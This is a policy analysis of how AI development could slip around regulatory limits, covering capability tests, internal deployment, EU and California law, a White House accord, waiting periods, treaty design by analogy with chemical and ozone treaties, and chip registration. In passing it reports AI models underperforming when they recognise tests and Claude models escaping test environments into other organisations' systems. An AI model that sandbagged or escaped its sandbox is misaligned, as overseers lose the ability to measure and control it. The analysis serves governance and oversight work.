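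Test settings affect scores even when companies test carefully. Kaplan's chart gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the version open to the public. That difference could easily account for the three-point gap.

A model may also underperform if it recognizes a test, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls. A company could hide a model's abilities on purpose. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors give a model a short round of extra training to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. The auditors would need access to the model's weights or the company's help.

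AI companies normally want high test scores, which can lead them to train to the test. The newsletter Interconnects AI argues that Chinese developers can keep up on almost any evaluation for which someone can build a matching training environment. Under a cap on tested capability, a high score would count against a company, so it would do better to improve skills that the test leaves out. But developers would still want high scores on the tests that decide when a cap is lifted. For example, if a cap is lifted once a monitor catches bad behavior in a standard set of cases, developers have a strong incentive to train for those cases.

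Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The best score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 90.2 percent in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores much above 93 percent are impossible without cheating, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. Pretraining loss doesn't reach a limit so quickly, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

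### What a combined limit would leave open

Kaplan proposes to keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. That access matters because Anthropic's strongest model, which scored 186.3, is used inside the company but has not been released.

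Limiting both pretraining loss and tested capability would close the gap that a cap on loss alone leaves for reinforcement learning. If a developer held its pretraining loss steady and did more reinforcement learning afterward, its model's capability score would rise. Raising the loss on purpose would achieve little, because the tests would still measure what the model can do.

The speed of research is the hardest of the four to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence had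 several plausible interpretations, so even full access might not produce a number reliable enough to trigger a limit.

Companies could still get around such a limit, mainly by doing research that they don't use yet. Loss and capability scores measure only models that exist, so a company at the limit could keep finding better training methods in small experiments and save them until the limit rises, much as Chinese buyers stockpiled chips before new export rules. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year during a nine-month pause, the company could then train a model as if it had almost four times as much compute. A developer that never accepted the limit could also get the unused methods through theft or leaks. Kaplan's measure of research speed would reveal some of this activity but would not stop it.

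Larsen and colleagues consider this stockpile a serious drawback, though one that almost any slowdown has in some form. They would still accept a cap on loss, because a delay is worthwhile unless the later catch-up does more harm than the extra time prevents. They would favor the cap much more strongly if it came with limits on research into pretraining methods.

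## How could AI development move around limits tied to model types or named actors?

A rule can also apply only to certain types of model, certain uses of a model by its developer, or named companies. It then does not restrict other types, uses and companies. The most important uncovered use here is internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside the company without releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their strongest models internal, though not because of any law.

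### What counts as a general-purpose model

The EU AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models, which show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for this. A model should count if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model that passes the test but can do only a narrow set of tasks does not count. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather. A broadly capable model can also count even if its training compute is below the threshold, so a developer can't escape these duties by training one just under the line.

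Specialized models can therefore grow without falling under these duties. The Commission's reasoning about weather models would probably also exclude a model that only designs proteins, although some of the misuse governments fear most is biological. Few developers would build a specialized model just to avoid the duties, because a general model has far more customers, but the gap matters more for someone who wants only the dangerous skill.

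A developer could also combine several models into one system. Suppose it trains five language models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each and adds a program that passes each task to the most suitable one. Training all five took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but none of them reaches the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The presumption applies to each model separately, and a European Commission FAQ describes an AI agent as typically a system with at least one general-purpose model in it. The Commission could still designate one of the five as a model with systemic risk. No developer is known to have split a model to stay below the threshold, and doing so would usually lose some of the benefit of training one model on everything.

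The EU AI Act exempts AI systems placed on the market for military, defense or national security purposes, according to Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*. A developer could therefore avoid the civilian requirements by first selling a powerful system to a defense ministry, though the Act would apply if someone later used the system for civilian purposes. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban also faced an overlap between military and civilian uses, but they chose to ban peaceful nuclear explosions too.

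The exemption for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lets developers skip some technical documentation if they publish a model under a free license and don't charge for it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so it gives the most advanced developers no reason to publish their weights.

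### Keeping a model inside the company

The European Union (2024) defines placing a model on the market as first making it available on the Union market. A developer that never releases a model might seem to be exempt, but the law is less generous than that. In the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of official answers, a model built into a company's own system escapes only if three conditions hold:

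- The company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others.
- Its use does not affect people's rights.
- It does not pose systemic risk.

Most frontier models would fail the third condition, and many would also fail the first. AI models write 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A company could hardly call a model inessential if that model writes the code for its products.

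The scope of the research exemption is less clear. The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that this exemption ends once employees start using a model for their work, because the Act covers systems that a company supplies "for own use in the Union". On this reading, an internal model stays exempt only if the company developed it and uses it solely for scientific research.

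That leaves at least two openings. The Act's wording on general-purpose models mentions placing them on the market but not a company's own use of them, and Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, acknowledges that the status of models used only internally is uncertain. A company could also argue that a model used only for AI research serves a purely scientific purpose. Many safety researchers consider this the most dangerous use, because each model could help produce a stronger successor. An American company whose staff use the model only in California could add that the model is not in use in the Union, though another clause covers systems whose output is used there.

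California is clearer. SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models.

Internal deployment was common before any of these laws took effect. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in March 2023. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that staff at both companies were debating whether to keep frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Their reason was that the newest models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some wanted to stop training new models.

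If the companies do keep these models internal, most of the change will belong in the baseline, because they would be acting on safety concerns rather than avoiding a rule. Either way, a regulator whose powers begin at release would lose sight of the most capable models.

The harm ratio for this channel is uncertain. Criminals and careless customers can't misuse a model they don't have access to. But according to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Companies also have a strong reason to use models they are afraid to sell, because internal models do valuable work. One helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis.

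### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that covers internal use directly. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the overall pace of the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, explains that developers would have to complete a risk assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases.

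The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. During the wait, a developer could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models, according to the passage that Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes. Amodei describes a wide range of ways in which AI already helps to build AI, from code that filters training data to a future model that builds its successor alone, and wants a line somewhere between them. Several ordinary tasks would be hard to place:

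| Use of the new model during the wait | Does it help build the next one? |
|---|---|
| Designing a better training method | Yes |
| Writing code to filter training data | Yes on a literal reading, but Amodei calls such work mundane |
| Answering questions so that a smaller model can learn from the answers | Yes, if the smaller model counts as a frontier model |
| Finding flaws in reinforcement learning tasks | Yes, but it also makes the next model safer |
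| Repairing security holes in the company's computers | Only indirectly |
| Explaining a research paper to an engineer | Sometimes, and an auditor would struggle to detect it |

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It allows safety and security work to continue, and that exemption is probably the easiest way around the limit. Kaplan reported that flawed reinforcement learning tasks had contributed to some of Anthropic's recent incidents. Fixing those tasks is real safety work, but it also improves the training of the next model. A company could do much of its capability research this way and truthfully call it safety work.

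Engineers would also go on working with the previous model, so the wait would slow research much less than its length suggests:

delay = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model)

If a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the old one, and developers keep using the old one during the wait, a 14-day wait delays the next model by 4.7 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 20 to 30. Häggström calculated that 14-day waits over six generations of models would add up to 84 days of delay, on the optimistic assumption that no progress happens during the waits. If research continues with the previous model, the total would be 28 days. The limit would have more effect as AI takes over more of the research. At a threefold speed-up, each 14-day wait would delay the next model by 9.3 days.

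The starting date is another weak point. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but developers save copies of a model during training, and a copy from the final week would be nearly as capable. A company could also advance in small steps, so that no model was "significantly" better than the one before. Both moves are conjecture, since nobody has yet tried to enforce such a rule.

Häggström calls Anthropic's offer inadequate and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. Anthropic has taken some more demanding steps, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and pausing the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. The pause itself shifts activity toward internal deployment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could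 grow over time.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, binds only the companies that chose to join. It is also a crisis agreement. In the months before the signing, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

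Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea for the accord while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, according to reporting collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support. The accord thus took about a week to draft, compared with ten days in Moscow for the test ban.

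The one-page text asks developers of frontier models for four layers of controls. It set no dates, but on December 3 the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed to, listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Layer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment and prevent unintended hacking | Plan by December 31, 2026; minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
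| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | December 31, 2026 |
| An outside auditor | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| An independent committee of the board | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The controls apply during training as well as deployment, so a signatory can't avoid them by keeping a model in-house. But development could move to companies that didn't sign. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (the December commitments list SpaceX in place of xAI). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Chinese developers were not part of the agreement.

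The accord carries no penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

For now the accord is too weak to displace much activity. A company that stays out saves little more than the price of an auditor, which is too little to make companies move research programs or customers change suppliers. That would change if Congress turned the four layers into law for the six signatories alone, or if auditors gained the power to stop a training run.

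### How California's revenue test works

SB 53 uses a general description instead of a list of names. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers owe a safety framework and the duties on internal use. Four imaginary companies show the effect:

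| Company | Largest training run (FLOP) | Revenue last year, with affiliates | Transparency reports | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with rich investors | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | Yes | No |
| The same start-up, owned by a large company | 2 × 10^26 | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Established developer with efficient methods | 8 × 10^25 | $5 billion | No | No |

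Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a large company from avoiding the limits by moving its research into a subsidiary with no sales, but the test does not count the revenue of an investor that owns a large stake in a start-up without controlling it. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until 2028.

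A young company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up can spend billions of investors' dollars on training before it sells anything, and one that builds models only for its own research might never earn much. Legislators presumably chose revenue because companies already report it and a revenue test exempts small firms that could not afford a compliance department.

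### Where activity could go

Some ways around limits on named companies are already in use, but outside the chip controls, there is no evidence that a limit caused the activity.

| Channel | Has it happened? | Did a limit cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller companies | No known case of a company staying small to avoid a rule | Conjecture |
| Affiliates | Yes, among buyers of restricted chips | Yes, under the chip controls; conjecture for safety rules |
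| Contractors | Developers use them widely | Conjecture |
| Staff who leave | Yes; former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic | No |
| Developers of open-weight models | Yes | No evidence so far |
| States outside an agreement | Yes, mainly China | No evidence so far |

A contractor could run experiments or produce training data that a signatory had promised to control. Amazon and Microsoft offer signatories' models to their cloud customers, and the accord does not specify who must monitor a model that a non-signatory runs.

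Employees can take their knowledge to a new company, and California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. But employees can't take the computing power, which costs far more than their salaries. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices and that rivals copied those practices to compete for staff. If he is right, strict limits may also draw some researchers to the companies that accept them.

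If the leading companies hold back their best models, open-weight models are probably the easiest substitute for customers to adopt. A customer can download one from a developer that never promised to hold back, and nobody can recall the copies later. Anthropic's pause on releases may test this, although no figures yet show customers leaving because of it.

The same pause could also slow open-weight developers. Some of them, especially in China, improve their models by distilling stronger American ones, and they can't query a model that its developer keeps internal. Through this channel, the leakage rate would be negative, because holding back one model would also weaken its competitors. The size of the effect depends on how much distillation helps them, which is still in dispute.

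China is the main worry for anyone proposing to slow American companies. Amodei says these companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed each new model by 20 to 30 days, as in the earlier example, the delay over six generations would be four to six months, or between a third and all of that lead. This would be displacement only if the limit also sped up Chinese developers, for instance by helping them win customers or staff from American rivals. Losing that time would be a drawback even without displacement, and Amodei pairs the proposal with coordination with China and tighter export controls.

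### Should rules cover developers or models?

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the best-known case for regulating developers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025. They argue that many risks come from what a company does as a whole, such as how it secures its research and uses models internally. A rule attached to one model tends to miss these activities, and it depends on measures such as training compute, which become outdated as methods change. They suggest that rules could instead cover companies based on their yearly spending on AI research.

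This approach deals well with the channels in the first half of this section. A regulator that supervises the company doesn't need to decide whether a model is general-purpose, how many models a system contains, or when a model left the research stage. A spending test would also cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which California's test partly misses.

One objection is that dangerous abilities get cheaper to develop. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $4 million in two years, which a company far below any likely spending threshold could afford. Supporters can reply that large developers usually reach a new ability first, so supervising them gives everyone else time to prepare. That is a good answer if the aim is early warning, but a weak one if the aim is to stop anyone from building a particular model.

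A developer could also avoid the rules by paying a contractor for research or recording part of its spending under another heading. Even if no company does this, competition can shift activity to firms the rules don't cover, as it did when bank rules gave shadow banks a cost advantage. Small AI companies would gain a similar advantage over supervised ones, but it would be modest as long as the supervised companies' duties were mainly reports and audits, which cost little compared with a training run.

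Rules for developers can't replace tests of models either, because a supervisor still has to know whether a particular model is dangerous. California already combines the two approaches, but its heavier duties apply only to companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The start-up in the table escapes those duties because its revenue is low, and the efficient developer escapes them because it uses little compute. A law that applied to companies above either threshold would cover both of them, along with many large companies that train no advanced models.

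## Which drafting choices have kept activity from moving, and which could work for AI?

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, have dealt with substitutes better than most of the agreements described so far. The convention bans every toxic chemical that someone intends as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has invented yet. The protocol lets its members tighten limits by a vote, and scientists check the results by sampling the air. Some governments and companies still evaded both treaties, and parts of the treaties' design would be harder to apply to AI.

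### Banning chemical weapons by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members. The OPCW, the agency in The Hague that carries it out, publishes the text, which counts toxic chemicals as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A water company can therefore keep tons of chlorine, but an army that puts the same chlorine in a bomb violates the convention.

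The convention also lists specific chemicals. Masterson (2020), in *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds*, explains that members must declare and destroy the agents on Schedule 1, the strictest list. Unlisted poisons are also banned as weapons, but governments don't have to declare them, so inspectors are less likely to find them.

Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists are thought to have developed, were missing from the lists for over twenty years. The OPCW's scientific advisers considered them in 2011 but found no information they could verify, according to *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022). In March 2018 a Novichok poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A second poisoning nearby that June killed a woman. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

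Some members called for a change to the lists that April, apparently without realizing that one of them had to make a formal request. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one in October. Russia then proposed a package of five groups of chemicals. In early 2019 the OPCW's Executive Council accepted the three countries' proposal and rejected Russia's, largely because one of the five groups did not meet the criteria. Russia and Burundi objected to these decisions, which sent both proposals to the full conference of members.

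Russia eventually dropped the disputed group, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on November 27, 2019. Chemistry World reports that they were the first additions to the lists since 1997. According to Costanzi Research, they took effect on June 7, 2020, almost 20 months after the formal request. Using a Novichok as a weapon was illegal throughout, so the delay affected only declarations and inspections.

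### What the purpose test did not prevent

Ten weeks after the new lists took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from nerve agent poisoning on a flight in Russia. The OPCW found that the agent resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not itself listed. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

The purpose test made the poisoning illegal anyway, but enforcing the ban was much harder. Russia asked for a visit by OPCW experts that never took place. In October 2021, 45 countries sent Russia formal questions and received many documents that did not answer them. By 2022 they had not requested a challenge inspection, the convention's strongest tool, which lets inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice.

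Navalny died in prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European governments announced that laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body (Government of Sweden, *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands*, 2026). Russia denied the accusation and argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't cover epibatidine (Kyiv Post, *‘Absurd Insinuations’*). That argument looks weak, because the convention's definition covers any chemical that can kill through its action on the body. But even with a clear definition, investigators still have to establish who used a poison, and a government can refuse to cooperate.

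There is a clearer sign of displacement in Syria, which joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up its declared stocks. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on two towns in 2018. Chlorine is not on the convention's lists. Syrian forces had also used sarin in 2017, so the move to chlorine was only partial.

A purpose test can also be vague. The convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theater where gunmen held hundreds of hostages. More than 100 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The convention's members did not decide until December 2021 that spraying incapacitating drugs was not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

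### How the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits

In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Formal talks on limits began in December 1986, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required developed countries to halve their production and use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1998. These gases were then common in spray cans, foam and refrigerators.

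The protocol limits the chemical, not the product:

national consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol limits CFCs whatever they are used for, so a company can't avoid the limits by moving them from spray cans to foam. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but their use in foam, refrigeration and cleaning continued to grow. The protocol also restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, so producers had little to gain by moving there.

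Under the adjustment procedure, members can tighten the limits on any listed chemical without a new treaty. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. Six months after formal notice, the change binds every member, including those that voted against it. In 1990 the members replaced the halving of CFCs with a full phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, which gives members regular occasions to act.

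Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This mattered because industry replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but do warm the climate. Since the treaty was meant to protect the ozone layer, negotiators probably wouldn't have included HFCs in 1987 even with more time.

The move from CFCs to HFCs reduced the warming caused by each kilogram of refrigerant. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, warms the climate about 1,430 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide, while the CFC it replaced warms it about 10,900 times as much. The harm ratio for climate in the leakage formula is therefore 1,430 ÷ 10,900, or 0.13, so even complete replacement, kilogram for kilogram, cut the warming effect by 87 percent. But demand for cooling kept growing, and without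 limits, HFCs could have added 0.3 to 0.5 degrees Celsius to global temperatures by 2100.

Countries first proposed limits on HFCs, a substitute for CFCs, in 2009 and agreed on them in October 2016 in Kigali, Rwanda. The Kigali Amendment cuts HFC production and use by 80 to 85 percent in stages that run to 2047. Extending the Montreal Protocol to this substitute took seven years, compared with two years to agree to end CFCs four years earlier than planned.

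### Finding the missing CFC-11

The protocol banned nearly all production of CFC-11, a gas for making foam, from 2010. Some continued to escape from old foam and equipment, but emissions should have declined. Scientists can check this without visiting a factory, because they know roughly how fast the gas breaks down in the atmosphere:

emissions = amount that breaks down − fall in the amount in the air

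In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling half as fast since 2012 as it had before. Emissions averaged about 54,000 tons a year from 2002 to 2012, then rose by about 13,000 tons a year, give or take 5,000. The most likely explanation was new production that no government had reported.

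The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11. In 2019 scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tons a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. China inspected factories and tightened control of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tons to 52,000 tons, close to the level before the increase.

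The CFC-11 emissions were a secret violation, not displacement, but air sampling can detect both. Sampling networks were running before the Montreal Protocol existed, and they tracked HFCs long before the Kigali Amendment limited them. But the networks took more than five years to reveal the violation, and large parts of the world had no station close enough to locate a source.

### Defining an AI limit by effect

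*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most ambitious attempt to ban dangerous AI by its effect. Members of its draft treaty would promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means", defined as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

That wording covers reinforcement learning, distillation and methods nobody has thought of yet. But no one can apply it directly, because there is no safe way to test whether a model meets the definition. The draft treaty therefore treats unauthorized development that breaks its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Breaking a numerical limit thus serves as proof of purpose, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention uses a purpose test to cover what its list misses.

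Below those limits, members would still have to avoid work that "materially advances" AI toward superintelligence. The purpose of a bomb full of chlorine is fairly obvious, but the same training run can produce a model for both medical research and weapons design. Governments would disagree about many such cases, and one that wanted to continue could interpret the phrase narrowly.

The EU AI Act uses a milder test of effect. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if it judges the model to be as capable as those above the threshold. It can consider the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a model it has missed. The main drawback is that developers can't tell from their compute figures alone whether the heavier duties will apply. They can ask the Commission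 to reconsider a designation, but generally only after six months.

Designation would work well for an efficient model that many people use, but less well for one that a company keeps internal, because the Commission may not know the internal model exists. Combined measures of loss and tested capability would give the Commission better evidence, but only if developers had to report them for models below the threshold.

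### Letting a body move the limit

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, recommends that any compute threshold come with a way to update it. Speed matters more here than it does for chemicals. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year and an update takes 20 months, as the Novichok listing did, the old threshold would be about 20 times too high by the time the new one took effect. With threefold improvement a year, it would be about six times too high.

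| Procedure | Who decides | When a change takes effect | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention list | The Executive Council, or all members if one objects | After almost 20 months for Novichoks | One member can delay it |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Two-thirds of voting members, with majorities in both groups of countries | Six months after notice | No single country |
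| EU designation of a model | European Commission | When the Commission decides | EU courts |
| Urgent change under the draft AI treaty | Head of the treaty's technical body | At once, for 30 days | The United States or China |

The European Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Act sets no formula for automatic changes.

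The draft treaty's limits could be changed much faster. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the training threshold, the size of computer cluster that members must register, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and each would have a veto.

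Under this arrangement, one official could stop research around the world for a month, and two governments would decide what happens next. Other countries could recommend amendments but not vote on them. Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty would be easier to change with fewer governments involved, and that these two lead the field anyway. That may be right, but the other members would have to accept rules that their rivals could rewrite.

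The veto also favors the weaker limit, because if China and the United States disagreed about a new AI method, the old threshold would return after 30 days, even if everyone knew it was too high. Keeping the stricter limit until both agreed to lift it would solve that problem, but governments would probably be more reluctant to sign. The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise, since its members can be outvoted on chemicals they have already agreed to limit but not on new ones. An AI agreement could similarly let a majority lower the compute threshold within a set range and require a new amendment for anything else.

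### Putting evaluators inside the companies

Air sampling can't measure AI training, and the closest equivalent is probably an evaluator who works inside the company and can see what it does with its models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations, each with an agreed scope.

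Evaluators with this access could detect moves that a compute report would not show, such as a company using a new model internally, labeling capability research as safety work, or saving better training methods until a limit rose. They could also start before any limit took effect, which would provide the baseline needed to estimate displacement later.

The drawback for the company is that outsiders learn its most valuable secrets. The redactions in METR's October assessment show how hard it is to publish evidence without helping competitors. Evaluators also depend on the company for access, which could make them reluctant to criticize it. The present arrangements depend on the companies' consent, but a law could guarantee access and protect evaluators from retaliation. Even then, an evaluator at Anthropic would not see what happened at a contractor or in another country.

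The draft treaty would go further and place auditors from the United States and China in selected high-risk organizations. This would be a problem for both American and Chinese companies, which would have to admit officials from their country's main rival.

The technical body would also monitor the training that the treaty still allowed. Members would report every run above 10^22 FLOP before it started and hand over the code and data for review. The body could then test the finished models to see whether the limits were still low enough. This would reveal progress made with training below the banned level, but it would place a heavy burden on ordinary researchers. A run of that size costs about $14,000 at the rental prices used earlier, and a university that wanted to do one would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

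### Registering the chips

Pretraining, reinforcement learning, distillation and inference all need chips, so controls on chips can cover a developer that switches methods. The draft treaty would require members to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared site. Members would have 120 days to submit a register of these clusters and would have to update it at least every 90 days. They would need approval to move chips and could not split up a cluster to avoid registration.

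Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could fairly easily find data centers with 10,000 or more chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The draft therefore also tracks new chips from the factory onward. This is practical because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Members could sell chips freely to one another under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell to outsiders. This gives countries a reason to join, as do the Montreal Protocol's trade rules.

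An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Better algorithms would shorten the time it needed to reach the same level of ability:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 24 months | 8 months | 12 weeks |
| 6× | 24 months | 4 months | 3 weeks |

Registration would therefore lose much of its value within a couple of years unless governments also slowed the improvement in algorithms or registered ever smaller clusters. Smaller clusters are harder to find and more people own them, so registering them would require much more surveillance.

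Barnett adds that governments may hide chips before an agreement starts, especially if they expect it, and may refuse inspections of military data centers. The draft treaty allows less physical access at sensitive sites. This might persuade military leaders to accept the treaty, but it would also make those sites the natural place to cheat.

### Limiting research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes general AI models more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict methods for training across scattered sites, better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. A technical division would decide which projects members had to monitor and which they had to forbid, and could revise those decisions as the field changed. Research on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted.

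These limits would address the largest gap in a compute threshold and discourage companies from saving up unused training methods. They are the most intrusive part of the draft. Members could not publish, teach or fund forbidden research, and officials could interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that only a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

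A 1946 US law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone discovered it, even outside the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The courts have therefore still not settled whether such a law violates free speech. A ban on publishing algorithms would raise the same question for a much larger field.

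Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that states may not let inspectors into classified programs. If AI systems can do the research themselves, inspectors will learn much less from interviewing people. This is already a practical concern, since AI writes most of the code at Anthropic.

### How much monitoring can the chips do?

Monitoring built into chips could reduce the need for inspectors. Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least developed. Current laws instead depend on the compute figures developers report, with no independent technical check.

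Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can use such records to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. Power meters can reveal a large computing site, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate.

A chip that securely counted its own operations would give better evidence. Ansari cites estimates that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and deploying enough of them another four years. Over those five and a half to eight years, training efficiency could improve several hundredfold even at the slow rate of threefold a year. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat.

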